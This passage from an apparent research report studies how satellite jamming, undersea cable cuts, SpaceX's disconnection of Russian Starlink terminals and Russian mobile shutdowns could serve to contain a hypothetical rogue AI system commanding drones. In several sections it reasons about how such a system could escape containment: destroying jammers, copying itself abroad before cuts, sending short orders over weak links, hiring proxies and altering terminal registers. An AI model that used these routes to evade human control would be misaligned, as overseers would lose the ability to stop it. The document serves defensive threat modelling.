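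A jammer can aim at the satellite instead, but the satellite can reduce its sensitivity in the jammer's direction. *Distributed Uplink Anti-Jamming in LEO Mega-Constellations via Game-Theoretic Beamforming* (2026) simulated a user surrounded by jammers and found that the satellite could block them with very little loss of speed when they were far from the user. So even this kind of jamming works best near the user. Network specialists in Iran told Filterwatch that the jammers there were probably portable or mounted on vehicles.

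### How much traffic was lost

Amir Rashidi of the Miaan Group, a human rights organisation, had heard from users in Iran and said that losses had reached 80 per cent in some areas, the highest figure in the news. Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* (2026) criticises journalists for then repeating this local peak as if it applied to the whole country. Rashidi also said that about 30 per cent of Starlink's traffic was disrupted early on, according to IranWire's *Iran Disables Musk’s Starlink Internet Network*.

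After the jamming intensified on 11 January, Filterwatch found losses of 10 to 40 per cent in some neighbourhoods and none in others. The losses changed from hour to hour, and most reports came from Tehran. NasNet, a group of Iranian Starlink users, said a software update had cut packet loss in Tehran from about 35 per cent to about 10 per cent. Stepanets believes the update let terminals find their position from Starlink's own signals instead of GPS. Cockayne (2026) reported in the Washington Times that connections were still unstable after the update and that, according to NasNet, the government kept adjusting its jamming.

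These figures come from single terminals or from users who chose to report, so they aren't a representative sample. *You Can't Block Space Internet* (Uren, 2026) cites activists' estimate that Iran had about 50,000 terminals. The figures are good evidence that the jamming was real and uneven, but they aren't enough to estimate what share of Starlink traffic Iran blocked nationally.

A lost packet also need not stop a message, because the sender can send it again. Suppose a link loses 40 per cent of its packets at random. If a terminal sends the same packet three times, the chance that at least one copy arrives is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 per cent. At 80 per cent loss, ten copies give a chance of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 per cent. Jamming tends to cause losses in bursts, so real messages may take longer, but short texts should usually get through. Video calls fail at much lower loss rates because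 they need a large, steady flow of data. Even so, videos of rows of body bags reached the outside world during the January shutdown.

The same difference would apply to the hundred drones. The loss rates in Tehran were high enough to disrupt remote control by live video, but probably too low to stop short messages such as "target 37 destroyed".

### Over cities or over a whole country

Iranian officials have given conflicting accounts of their success against Starlink. On 30 September 2026 a deputy communications minister said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab took this as an admission that the shutdowns depended on infrastructure the state physically controls (*Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026*, 2026). But in October the head of the National Cyberspace Centre, Mohammad-Amin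 Aghamiri, said that the January operation against Starlink terminals had succeeded completely, according to InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026).

Outside experts disagree about how well the jamming worked. Samson and Brett (2026) wrote in *The Counterspace Surge*, a summary of the Secure World Foundation's yearly review of weapons against satellites, that Iran had used spoofing to knock people offline "briefly". Stepanets saw no evidence of significant suppression anywhere. The Militarnyi article gives the view of Skylinker, a website Stepanets runs, so it is not a second independent opinion. There is much less evidence from the war. In April, Tom's Hardware and Semafor wrote of "military-grade jamming", but that description comes from a January interview with IranWire.

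The available evidence suggests that Iran degraded Starlink in parts of Tehran, and perhaps in other large cities, but did not fully block it even there. Nothing shows that it blocked the service nationwide, and the country's size makes that unlikely. A jamming zone ten kilometres across covers about 79 square kilometres, so covering Tehran's roughly 700 square kilometres would take at least nine such zones, and covering Iran's 1.65 million would take around 21,000. GPS interference can cover larger areas, but software updates can make terminals less dependent on GPS. These estimates apply to jammers on the ground. A country with jammers in space might achieve more, but The Space Review considers it highly unlikely that Iran has any.

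Partial denial might still help a force defending one town. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cross a jammed zone in six minutes, but if its target were inside the zone, it would lose its video just before it attacked. However, the jammers would not affect drones elsewhere, and a rogue AI system could attack the jammers first.

Iran's other measures relied on frightening people. Police searched homes for terminals, flew drones over rooftops to find them, and could threaten users with long prison sentences or death. Such threats would not deter machines, although human forces could still use a terminal's radio emissions to find and destroy it. Cutting the electricity might do more, because the depot could not recharge its drones without generators.

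SpaceX, which owns Starlink, also did not cooperate with Iran. The company can switch off service over a region or disconnect particular terminals, as it did to Russian forces in Ukraine in February 2026. An international radio regulator had urged Norway, which shares responsibility for registering the satellites, to have the terminals in Iran disabled, but SpaceX kept them running and waived the fees. Even a government with influence over the company may not be able to keep an enemy off the network. The United States says Iran itself used Starlink in attacks on American forces, as the Greek news site iefimerida.gr reported in *ΗΠΑ* (2026).

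## Undersea cable cuts: less capacity, rarely silence

Egypt and Iran cut off their populations without damaging undersea cables. Cable damage is far more common than a national shutdown and usually has far less effect. About 500 cable systems carry nearly all international data, and they suffer 150 to 200 faults a year, according to *Media Enquiries & Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) from the ICPC, a cable industry body. The ICPC attributes 70 to 80 per cent of these faults to human accidents, mainly with fishing gear and anchors. Most users never notice the faults because operators move the traffic to other cables.

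### What recent cuts did to traffic

On 17 and 18 November 2024, two Baltic Sea cables broke about 100 kilometres apart, one linking Finland to Germany and the other Lithuania to Sweden. Investigators concluded that a Chinese ship, the Yi Peng 3, had severed both by dragging its anchor. Aben, writing for RIPE NCC, measured the effect using devices that regularly test the routes between them. Latency, the time data takes to arrive, rose on 20 to 30 per cent of the paths, which suggests that traffic was taking longer routes. Aben found no sign of higher packet loss.

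Four cables broke in the Red Sea in September 2025. Providers in India and the United Arab Emirates lost some of the foreign carriers that connected them to the wider internet, and moved traffic to the rest. One network in Yemen fell back on satellite service. Connections between data centres in Mumbai and Frankfurt were slower for days. But Madory (2025) described the effect on overall traffic as "subtle" in *Subsea Cables Parted in Red Sea Again*, since several large cables on the same route still worked. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, measured negligible packet loss on many routes. Ponraj's *Anchors Aweigh, Networks Down* reports that users noticed slow video calls, delayed payments and unstable cloud applications.

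West Africa fared worse in March 2024, when an underwater landslide off Côte d'Ivoire damaged at least four cables. Latency rose by only 20 to 30 milliseconds on the paths that Hestina (2025) examined, but packet loss rose too. Longer routes alone would not increase packet loss, so the remaining links were probably overloaded. The damage disrupted service in at least 13 countries and left several Nigerian banks offline.

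### Three long outages out of 44 damages

*Submarine Cables Face Increasing Threats Amid Geopolitical Tensions and Limited Repair Capacity* (2025), by the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, lists these incidents among 44 publicly reported cable damages in 2024 and the first half of 2025, some of which happened together. Only three incidents, all in 2024, caused long and serious outages: the West African landslide, damage in the Red Sea in February, and damage off South Africa in May. Most faults never become public, so the share that cause serious outages must be even smaller than this count suggests.

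*Navigating Hostile Waters* (Mauldin, 2026) recounts how a missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement hit a cargo ship, whose dragging anchor damaged three cables in the Red Sea. The ship drifted for two weeks before it sank. One telecoms company estimated that the damage disrupted 25 per cent of traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East. Another estimated that it affected up to 70 per cent of traffic between Europe and Asia, according to Total Telecom's *Submarine cable damage in the Red Sea severely underestimated*. Both estimates count all affected traffic, much of which operators could reroute, so they don't measure how much traffic stopped.

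Recorded Future identifies three conditions that worsened the most severe outages: too few alternative cables, cables that share a route, and too little repair capacity.

The number of alternative routes explains much of the difference in how cable damage affects neighbouring countries. After the damage in May 2024, Kenya moved traffic to another cable, while Tanzania had fewer options and suffered more. The Republic of Congo, which had lost most of its traffic in the cable incident of January 2026, stayed connected through backup routes when a cable failed on 29 October, according to Telecompaper's *WACS subsea cable completes repairs after 29 October disruption*. Syria had fewer backup routes, and damage to one cable to Egypt severely disrupted service across the country, according to Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption*.

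Extra cables help less if one accident can break several of them. *Disjoint in Name Only* (Sahoo and Acharya, 2026) examined 68 cable systems on 12 intercontinental routes. Depending on the route, 31 to 100 per cent of cable pairs came ashore in the same coastal zone, 25 kilometres in radius. Ten of the eleven pairs damaged together in 2024 also shared a landing zone. This is limited support for using shared landing zones to predict joint damage, because cables on the same route often share a zone anyway, and the West African landslide broke cables out at sea.

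Repair capacity determines how long an outage lasts. Nikolich and Gallo (2026), in *Who Repairs the Internet in Wartime?*, count about 22 ships in the world equipped to repair undersea cables. They point out that an attacker could overwhelm this fleet by damaging cables in several places faster than the ships can mend them. In February 2023, damage to all five of Vietnam's cables removed 75 per cent of its data capacity, and nearby repair ships were busy. The average repair that year took 40 days, but individual cases varied widely:

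| Damage | Cables | Time to full repair | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baltic Sea, November 2024 | 2 | Within 2 weeks | ICPC |
| West Africa, October 2026 | 1 | 18 days | Telecompaper |
| Red Sea, September 2025 | 4 | 5 months for three; the fourth was still out in March 2026 | Mauldin |
| Red Sea, February 2024 | 3 | 6 months | Mauldin |
| Vietnam, February 2023 | 5 | 9 months | Nikolich and Gallo |

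The repair is fairly simple. A crew retrieves the broken ends, splices in a new section and lays the cable back down. But the ship may have to stay in one place for days, which is dangerous in a war, and it needs permission to enter territorial waters, which can take a month or more to get, according to Scientific American's *Iran’s cable threats expose the aging fleet that fixes the Internet*. In the Red Sea, Yemen's government refused to let one cable's owners start repairs because one of them, a Yemeni company, had a branch controlled by the Houthis.

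A government that cut its own cables to contain an AI system could wait weeks or months for repairs. Egypt, by contrast, restored most of its routes within half an hour when it ended its 2011 internet shutdown.

Recorded Future also counted five incidents around Taiwan in 2024 and 2025, each involving one cable. Taiwan jailed the captain of a Chinese-crewed freighter for damaging one of the cables. But deliberate damage is hard to prove, and the ICPC believes there has been no verified case of state sabotage since the Second World War.

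Taiwan's Matsu Islands, close to the Chinese coast, depend on two cables. Both broke in February 2023. A microwave radio link restored only about 5 per cent of the bandwidth, though that is more than enough for short messages. Full service did not return until April.

### How much traffic crosses the Strait of Hormuz

Iran's 2026 war with the United States and Israel drew attention to the cables beneath the Strait of Hormuz, but nobody had damaged them by late May, according to Cochrane's *Dallo stretto di Hormuz dipende anche internet* (2026). In October, two Iranian security officials said that Iran had detailed plans to attack Gulf cables if the war resumed, and one said that it would also try to prevent repairs (The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026)). Two weeks later, at least four ships, including three tankers under American sanctions,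 reportedly slowed, circled and switched off their tracking systems near important cables, according to Ynetnews' *Iran-linked ships spotted hovering over subsea internet cables after threats, report says* (2026).

Estimates of what such an attack would disrupt differ by a factor of at least 30. Al Habtoor Research Centre's *What If* (2026) reports that 17 cable systems in the strait carry nearly 30 per cent of international internet traffic. TeleGeography, the telecoms research firm where Mauldin works, puts the share at less than 1 per cent of international bandwidth. The ICPC cites TeleGeography's figure and counts five active cable segments in the strait.

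The figures appear to describe different places. The gap between them is too large to be explained by the difference between bandwidth, which is a link's capacity, and traffic, which is what people send over it. The research centre's table lists 13 cable systems, with only five routed through Hormuz and another five through the Red Sea. Cochrane writes that the whole route through Egypt and the Red Sea to the Gulf carries about 30 per cent of global traffic, yet the summary above the article assigns a third to cables in the Persian Gulf. The research centre's figure probably comes from a similar mix-up, and the ICPC warns that some published figures actually describe the wider region.

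Even for the Red Sea, 30 per cent looks too high. In *The Red Sea*, Mauldin (2024) estimated that the cables there carry over 90 per cent of capacity between Europe and Asia. In October 2026, Mauldin put the Red Sea's share at around 10 per cent of traffic between world regions and about 3 per cent of all international demand. These figures are compatible because each is a share of a larger total than the one before. CSIS's *The Strategic Future of Subsea Cables* gives an older figure of about 17 per cent of global internet traffic.

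The figure of less than 1 per cent is the right one for the strait itself. An attack there would mainly affect the Gulf states, though Mauldin expects the effects to vary among them. Bahrain, Kuwait and Qatar have land connections to Saudi Arabia, most of the Emirates' cables come ashore outside the strait, and Saudi Arabia gets most of its bandwidth from the Red Sea coast. The land routes might not have room for all the diverted traffic, and in March only one repair ship was inside the Gulf. The cables run close together through Omani waters, so an attack could damage those that serve Iran. Mike Constable, a cable consultant quoted in Scientific American, considers the landing stations on shore more vulnerable because drones can reach them.

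### A network of machines under cable faults

Bitcoin offers some evidence of how cable damage affects machines that coordinate by exchanging messages. Its thousands of computers keep a shared record of payments by sending one another updates, with no central controller. In *Bitcoin Under Stress*, Wu and Neumueller (2026) matched 68 confirmed cable faults between 2014 and 2025 with counts of the Bitcoin computers that others could reach. In 87 per cent of cases, the count changed by less than 5 per cent.

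Much of this resilience comes from where the computers are. The West African landslide affected 13 countries, but at most seven of the computers counted were in them. A rogue AI system would have the same advantage if it ran mostly in well-connected countries, but not if it were confined to a remote region.

Accidents also understate what a planned attack could do. Wu and Neumueller simulated removing undersea connections between countries until a tenth of the computers lost contact with the main network. They had to remove between 72 and 92 per cent of the connections at random, depending on the year, but only 20 per cent when they chose those on which the most routes depended. The model contains 354 connections, so a planned attack would still have to sever about 70. The model also leaves every land connection intact. Attacks on the companies that host the computers had the same effect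 after removing about 5 per cent of routing capacity, which is why RAND's studies also look at targets other than cables.

### Sending an order and copying a model

Cable damage hinders an AI system from copying itself much more than from giving orders, because a copy is much larger than an order. An order that lists a few targets and times might take up 1 kilobyte, or 8,000 bits. A 2,400-bit-per-second satellite phone link could send it in about three seconds. If the AI model takes up 1 terabyte, a billion times as much, sending it over the same link would take more than a century.

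An undamaged connection of 10 gigabits per second could transfer the model in about 13 minutes. If a cut left the AI system with only 100 megabits per second, the transfer would take about 22 hours. Engineers might use those hours to find the receiving computer and shut it down. The order would still arrive in a fraction of a second, even by a longer route. The defenders would have to remove nearly all the remaining capacity, including satellite links, to delay the order noticeably.

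The delay also offers only limited containment. At 100 megabits per second, the system could send 43 copies, one after another, during an average 40-day repair. Undersea cuts would not affect transfers between data centres in the same country. If the system had placed a copy abroad before the cut, it would need to send only a short command to start that copy.

Cable cuts can do more in places served by one or two cables. The 2022 eruption cut Tonga off for five weeks. Svalbard, a Norwegian archipelago that hosts a large satellite ground station, has two cables to the mainland, and Nikolich and Gallo report that Russian submersibles rehearsed disabling both in spring 2026. In such a place, cutting the cables could trap an AI model in a local data centre, although a satellite phone could still send orders.

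Remote control from abroad is also vulnerable. If each of the hundred drones sends 5 megabits of video per second to a distant data centre, they need 500 megabits per second in total. If a cut left only 100 megabits per second, the AI system could steer at most twenty drones as before. It would have to accept lower-quality video or leave the other drones to fly on stored orders.

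## Ukraine, February 2026: Russian forces lose Starlink

In the first days of February 2026, SpaceX disconnected the Starlink terminals that Russian forces were using in Ukraine and kept most of Ukraine's running. This cut, made from inside SpaceX's own network, had far more effect than Iran's jamming, which weakened Starlink in parts of Tehran, or most cable faults, which only slow traffic. Because it hit an army in the middle of a battle, it is better evidence than any national blackout of how losing its link affects a fighting force.

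### How Russian units came to depend on Starlink

SpaceX has never officially sold Starlink in Russia, but reports that Russian troops were using it appeared in 2024. According to The Insider's *No connection*, suppliers imported the terminals through other countries and opened accounts there in the names of front people. The terminals worked because Starlink was active in much of occupied Ukraine, partly at Ukraine's request, as Kyiv Independent's *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access across front line* explains. Nobody has published a reliable count of the terminals, but The Washington Times (2026) wrote of thousands.

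Russia's own communications equipment was poor. The country had spent decades and hundreds of billions of roubles on a digital network to link headquarters, scouts, artillery and aircraft, but the network still did not fully work, according to *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?* (Kolomychenko, 2026). Gonets, a Russian satellite system, could carry only short text messages, while a Starlink dish gave a unit fast internet almost anywhere.

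Command posts used that internet connection to watch live video from reconnaissance drones, correct artillery fire and guide small assault groups through gaps in the Ukrainian line. The Insider notes that such infiltration works only if somebody coordinates the groups, supplies them and supports them with fire. Units wanted terminals so close to the fighting that some mounted them on horses.

Russian forces later began using Starlink to control long-range drones, which provoked the cut. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, traced this use in *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). In November 2025 Rubikon, a special drone unit of the Russian defence ministry, began fitting Starlink terminals to the Molniya, a cheap drone with an average range of 30 kilometres, so that pilots could steer it by live video well beyond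 that distance. In January 2026 Russian forces did the same with the larger BM-35. Serhii Beskrestnov, an electronic warfare specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, put the BM-35's range with Starlink at up to 500 kilometres.

Live video let the pilots chase moving vehicles. On 30 January Rubikon published footage of strikes on dozens of targets along the highway between Pokrovsk and Pavlohrad, at claimed distances of 26 to more than 70 kilometres behind the front. The highway is part of the Ukrainian army's main supply route in western Donbas, according to Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026).

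Three days earlier, drones had hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed at least five people. Ukraine cited the attack as grounds for acting against Starlink-guided drones, although Beskrestnov thought the pilots might have used a mesh network instead of Starlink.

### The speed limit, the whitelist and the switch-off

By 31 January SpaceX had imposed a speed limit that disconnected any terminal moving too fast. Accounts of the limit range from 70 to 90 kilometres per hour, and TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* gives approximately 75 to 90. The BM-35 flies faster than any of these limits, at 150 to 200 kilometres per hour. SpaceX could apply the limit without a list of users because a dish in a trench never moves that fast. Meduza reports that Ukrainian terminals kept working because they had access to Starshield, SpaceX's military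 service.

A speed limit did not stop Russian command posts from using Starlink. On 2 February Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced a whitelist: SpaceX would disconnect every terminal in Ukraine not registered with the authorities. Soldiers submitted their terminal numbers through DELTA, the army's battlefield management system, and civilians used a state website or public service centres. On the morning of 4 February Fedorov was still urging commanders to submit their terminal numbers, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Fedorov calls on commanders to verify their Starlink terminals* (2026).

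That evening, Russian channels began reporting that terminals had failed all along the front, according to Kyiv Post's *Musk Shuts Down Russian Army Starlink Terminals in Ukraine*. On 5 February, Fedorov confirmed that SpaceX had blocked the Russian terminals and that the first registered terminals were working.

Published dates for the cut differ. The Institute for the Study of War and Adams's BBC report, *Musk cuts Starlink access for Russian forces*, give 1 February. *Russians cut off from the Starlink system*, from the Polish research centre OSW, gives 5 February. The earlier date fits the first measures against drones, and the later one fits the general switch-off, which started on the evening of 4 February. The effect on ground troops is therefore best measured from the night of 4 to 5 February.

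Some Ukrainian terminals stopped working as well. Many units relied on dishes that volunteers and donors had bought, and some had not registered them in time. Kyiv Post reported widespread failures and said that the National Guard, the Territorial Defence and civilian volunteers might have suffered most. The whitelist was updated only once a day, so units that registered late had to wait. Beskrestnov apologised for the trouble and later said that it had caused Ukrainian forces no serious problems because the vast majority of users had registered. He was responsible for the issue, so he had reason to play down the failures, but no source describes a Ukrainian unit losing a position because of them.

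### Whether Russian command collapsed

As the terminals failed, Beskrestnov wrote that "all command of [Russian] troops has collapsed" and that assaults had stopped in many areas. A Ukrainian government communications centre called Russian command "virtually paralyzed". Both were speaking for the Ukrainian side, within about a day of the switch-off.

Other Ukrainian accounts from the same day were more cautious. The General Staff's morning report described less fighting overall but continuing assaults, particularly near Huliaipole and Pokrovsk. Russian aircraft had dropped 233 glide bombs on Wednesday the 4th, about as many as usual. A deputy battalion commander in a marine brigade told the Kyiv Independent that the assaults had slowed but not stopped, while the chief of staff of the Azov Corps reported seeing no noticeable change yet.

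Russian officials denied any harm, and one general said that only individual units had used Starlink, mainly to mislead the enemy. Russian war bloggers dismissed this. Alexander Sladkov, one of the best known, wrote that control over parts of the front had fallen back to its 2022 level. Such admissions deserve more weight than the official denials because they embarrass the writer's own side, though some bloggers had a motive to exaggerate because they wanted money for new equipment. *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* (Naber, 2026) quotes a Russian soldier, overheard by a Ukrainian unit, who said his side had only "radios, cables and pigeons" left.

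Observers outside the two armies thought that losing Starlink disrupted Russian command without causing it to collapse. Kolomychenko expected slower communications and worse coordination of mobile groups, but did not expect command systems to fail. According to Trench Art, Colonel Ants Kiviselg, the head of Estonia's military intelligence, said that the cut had disrupted command, fire orders and coordination between units, but that "we can't say the Russian chain of command has collapsed". Russian headquarters still had cables and fixed satellite dishes. Kitachayev (2026), in *1 Month In, How Has Starlink Shutdown Impacted Russia’s War Effort?*, reports an analyst's view that infantry and drone teams near the front suffered most because they have to keep moving.

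### Fewer strikes deep behind the front

The evidence is strongest for long-range drones. The Institute for the Study of War found that Rubikon kept posting about strikes after 4 February but stopped giving detailed locations, and inferred that losing Starlink was hurting its campaign. The Insider found no Rubikon video of a strike deep in the Ukrainian rear after the start of February.

Rubikon's silence is weak evidence by itself, since the unit could have been hiding where it was striking. But Ukrainian soldiers also reported that Molniyas had disappeared from the supply roads of the Dnipropetrovsk region. The speed limit explains why, since a pilot can't chase a truck if the link fails whenever the drone flies at normal speed.

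The institute concluded that the loss of Starlink was already reducing the intensity, precision and depth of strikes on supply lines, but it did not expect strikes closer to the front to end. On 17 February a Ukrainian military spokesman said that Russian forces near Zaporizhzhia were using fewer small drones but dropping more glide bombs. Russia also kept sending long-range drones against power stations, which don't move, so the drones can hit them without a pilot watching live video.

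### Assaults and territory

According to The Insider, Ukraine's General Staff counted 338 combat engagements on 1 February and never more than 200 a day from 2 to 8 February. The loss of Starlink doesn't explain this drop, which came at least two days before the terminals failed en masse. The average for January and February was around 180 a day, so 1 February was an unusually violent day. One Ukrainian drone operator told Adams that Russian forces had lost half their capacity for attack, but these counts show no drop of that size after the cut.

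Territory is easier to follow, because DeepState, a Ukrainian mapping project, and the Institute for the Study of War both publish estimates of how much land changes hands. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Moscow’s territorial gains falter as world marks fourth anniversary of Russia’s invasion* (2026) gives DeepState's figures. NV's *Ukraine pushes Russian forces back, no defense collapse on front predicted* and Ukrinform's *Ukraine regains more ground than it loses in February* give the institute's figures. The figures don't cover exactly the same weeks.

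| Week | DeepState | Institute for the Study of War |
|---|---|---|
| Last of January | Russia gains 90 sq km | Russia gains 141 sq km |
| First of February | Russia gains 53 sq km | no figure |
| Second of February | Russia gains 28 sq km | Russia gains 74 sq km |
| Third of February | Russia gains 21 sq km | Ukraine gains 33 sq km, net |
| Fourth of February | no figure | Ukraine gains 57 sq km, net |

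Both sets of figures show the Russian advance slowing sharply, although they disagree about whether Ukraine was gaining ground by the third week.

The news agency AFP published a much larger number at the time, calculating from the institute's data that Ukraine had retaken 201 square kilometres between 11 and 15 February, its fastest gain since 2023. But BSS's *Ukraine made fastest battlefield gain in 2.5 years last week* (2026), which carried the AFP report, shows that analysts thought Russia controlled only 72 of those square kilometres and that Moscow had merely claimed the other 129. Gwara Media reported that a Ukrainian soldier laughed at the news because the villages in question had been free for two months. A Ukrainian army spokesman denied that there had been a major counter-offensive. The Insider's more cautious estimate is 49 square kilometres.

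Several other changes could have slowed the Russian advance. Ukraine had moved large forces to the south. On 10 February the Russian government began slowing Telegram, which many Russian units used to share coordinates and drone footage, though it agreed to delay this in the war zone. Some Ukrainian soldiers pointed to the weather and troop rotations. The advance had also been losing speed for months before the cut. Russia took about 600 square kilometres in November 2025 but lost a net 116 in April 2026, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *ISW* (2026), and the Institute for the Study of War named the Starlink ban as one of several possible causes. The cut probably helped Ukraine take ground in February, but nobody has separated its effect from those of the other changes.

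### Radio, cable, mesh and other satellites

Without Starlink, many Russian units went back to radios, often Chinese civilian models that need a relay station beyond 10 to 15 kilometres. Ukrainians could listen in, and one soldier told Adams that it had become easier to understand what the Russians were doing. Other Russian units laid telephone wire or fibre-optic cable. Kyiv Post cited Russian reports of couriers carrying memory sticks and paper maps, but could not confirm them.

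Some units moved their internet equipment further back and sent the signal forward through chains of Wi-Fi antennas. The antennas work best on high structures, where the people installing them are easy to see, and Ukrainian drone operators attacked them.

By 9 February, according to Beskrestnov, Russia was delivering large numbers of terminals for its own Yamal and Express satellites. Yamal satellites are geostationary, so each stays about 36,000 kilometres above one point on the equator. A video image takes roughly a quarter of a second to travel up and back down, and the pilot's command takes just as long. In that half-second a drone flying at 150 kilometres per hour covers about 20 metres, which makes it hard to hit a moving truck. Soldiers complained that wind shifted the dish, that it was large enough to reveal their position to the enemy, and that 50 gigabytes of data cost 6,000 roubles.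 A single video feed of 5 megabits per second would use that much data in 22 hours.

Mesh networks, in which drones relay one another's signals to the operator, were a better way to control drones. Russia had this technology before it lost Starlink. Beskrestnov believed that a mesh guided the Shahed drones that killed at least 12 people on a miners' bus on 1 February. But Russia has to keep many drones in the air at once, each with the right modem, to match one drone with a Starlink dish.

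Russian forces also tried to get back onto the whitelist. They paid Ukrainians to register terminals for them, and Ukrainian officials accused Russia of blackmailing the families of prisoners of war into doing so. One Russian channel claimed to know of 200 successful registrations. Ukrainian activists set up a fake registration service, which collected details of 2,425 Russian terminals. Ukrainian artillery and drones then attacked many of those near the front.

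### How long the advantage lasted

Forecasts in February of how long Ukraine would benefit from the cutoff ranged from a few weeks to six months or more. A Ukrainian drone operator told the Kyiv Independent that it would give Ukraine "a few weeks". Ivan Stupak, a former Ukrainian intelligence officer, expected about three months, possibly longer. The commander of a Ukrainian drone brigade said six months, and the Institute for the Study of War thought Russia would need at least that long to recover even some of its former ability to strike supply lines.

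OSW's account suggests that the worst disruption for ordinary units lasted only several days. The drones took much longer to recover. In June, 24 Kanal's *Зраджують за 100 доларів* reported that Russian use of Starlink had risen considerably again with the help of paid collaborators, but in July RBC-Ukraine described such cases as isolated. Both accounts can be true if use had grown from almost nothing.

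Russia's longer-term answer is Rassvet, its own network of satellites in low orbit. Russia launched 32 satellites in two batches, in March and July, according to Ukrainian intelligence figures repeated by the Russian state news site Vesti. Analysts described the network as slow to launch and partly broken, but it was already steering drones over the front by October, according to *As Starlink Falters for Ukraine, Russia's Rival Rassvet Network Is Already Flying* (Kirichenko, 2026). *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations* (Defense Express) reports that Ukrainian intelligence later found satellite equipment in a Molniya drone, but that the scale of use remains unclear. A third batch reached orbit by 4 December, according to *Russia puts a third batch of Rassvet satellites in orbit* (Vivdych, 2026).

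Rassvet is still tiny compared with Starlink, which has more than 10,000 satellites. Its few dozen satellites in low orbit must leave long gaps in coverage. Much of the evidence that Rassvet has military uses comes from Ukrainian intelligence, which wants Ukraine's allies to take the threat seriously. Even so, the six-month forecast looks about right for the first signs of recovery, but too short for a full recovery.

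### Why the cut worked

The cut was possible because one company controlled the service, it could tell the two armies' terminals apart, and people did most of the coordinating on the Russian side.

SpaceX could act within days because every Starlink connection passes through its network. Ukraine did not have to find or jam thousands of dishes, and Russia could not overrule the company. Two experts quoted by Semafor called SpaceX "a gatekeeper in orbit". The same control later hurt Ukraine, when new speed limits disconnected its own drones in October 2026. Field radios, cables and mesh networks have no equivalent owner, and Ukraine has no influence over the owner of Rassvet. *For years Ukraine could jam or switch off Russia's battlefield comms* (Vivdych, 2026) suggests that Rassvet may be the first Russian link that Ukraine can neither jam nor switch off.

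Human commanders fighting AI-operated forces could use this method only if those forces depended on a network whose owner was willing to help and still controlled it.

Telling users apart was just as important, because both armies relied on Starlink and a blackout would have hurt Ukraine at least as much as Russia. SpaceX could identify a terminal by its number, speed and position, and Stupak expected the company to find even a falsely registered terminal if it was on the Russian side of the front. The Russian terminals had never been on Ukraine's list, so excluding them required no decisions about individual terminals.

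Sorting the terminals would be harder after a defection. The hundred drones belonged to the human side until that morning, so any Starlink terminals they carried would already be on the whitelist, and someone would have to remove the right ones. There might be no front line to separate loyal units from rogue ones, and one dish at the depot could serve both the AI system and the human mechanics. If AI systems also maintained the register, they could remove the human commanders' terminals instead. They could also hire proxies, as Russia did, and a 24 Kanal headline put the price of a collaborator at $100.

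How much each Russian activity suffered depended largely on whether people directed it by remote control, by exchanging messages or by giving instructions beforehand. Pilots steered the long-range drones by remote control, and those strikes largely stopped. Assault groups exchanged messages with their command posts, and their attacks slowed in some places and continued in others. Glide bombs fly to targets that crews choose beforehand, so losing Starlink did not reduce their number. It also did not affect drones that pilots control through a fibre-optic cable.

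Russia's substitutes for Starlink also failed partly because its drones relied on human pilots. Troops complained that Yamal satellite service was only good enough "to send a message", which is too little for piloting a drone remotely but would be plenty for drones that choose their own targets.

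## Russia's mobile internet shutdowns and drones that need no link

SpaceX could disconnect Russian terminals because it could tell them apart from Ukrainian ones. Russia has a harder problem on its own mobile networks, where a Ukrainian drone with a SIM card looks much like a phone. Since May 2025 the authorities have therefore cut mobile data for everyone across whole districts and regions. Egypt and Iran imposed blackouts to control people, but the official purpose of Russia's cuts is to stop armed drones. Whether the cuts work depends on how much a drone can do with only its onboard computer.

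### How the shutdowns spread

The cuts began around the Victory Day holiday in May 2025, when the authorities restricted mobile internet in 40 regions, according to The Insider's *We’re back to good old text messages*. Na Svyazi, a Russian monitoring project, counted 68 cuts in May and 655 in June. In July there were over 2,000, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia breaks world record for imposed online blackouts in July* (2025). The Insider's lower figure for July, 1,470, probably dates from before the month ended.

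Kolomychenko (2025), in *How Far Will the Kremlin Take Its Internet Crackdown?*, put the average in December at 2,000 shutdowns a month. Goble (2026), in *Mobile Internet Switched Off across Russia Almost 12,000 Times in 2025*, reports about 1,700 a month for the autumn and 11,900 for the year. The annual total supports the lower figure, since subtracting the shutdowns from May to August leaves about 7,200 for the last four months, or 1,800 a month.

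These totals depend heavily on what counts as one shutdown. Russian Election Monitor's *Internet Down, Voting On* (2026) points out that Na Svyazi relies largely on user reports. Top10VPN's *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* merges similar outages that happen at the same time, and it counted only 57 in Russia in the whole year.

At first, local officials gave most of the orders. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the digital rights group Internet Protection Society, told The Insider that a regional emergency headquarters typically declares a drone threat and writes to the mobile operators. State filtering equipment can instead block the base stations' traffic. Na Svyazi said that mayors, governors and local emergency officials could all order a shutdown, and that the operators had no clear guidance on when to restore service. Sometimes one operator went offline in a district while its competitor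 stayed online, so a drone using the competitor's network could have kept its link.

The cuts have continued throughout 2026. In March the authorities partially shut down mobile internet in Moscow and St Petersburg, both of which had already had cuts in 2025 (OSW, *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns*, 2026; The Insider), and The Moscow Times (2026) reported restrictions in an average of 63 regions a day. On 21 September, local monitors listed 59 regions. *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) gives a much smaller count of 80 incidents in 36 regions between 15 September and 20 October, from Amnezia, which provides software for evading internet blocks. That is only about two incidents a day, so Amnezia must be using a stricter definition than the other monitors. Amnezia also noticed that shutdowns had begun to hit several regions or operators at once, which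 suggests that central authorities are taking over from local ones.

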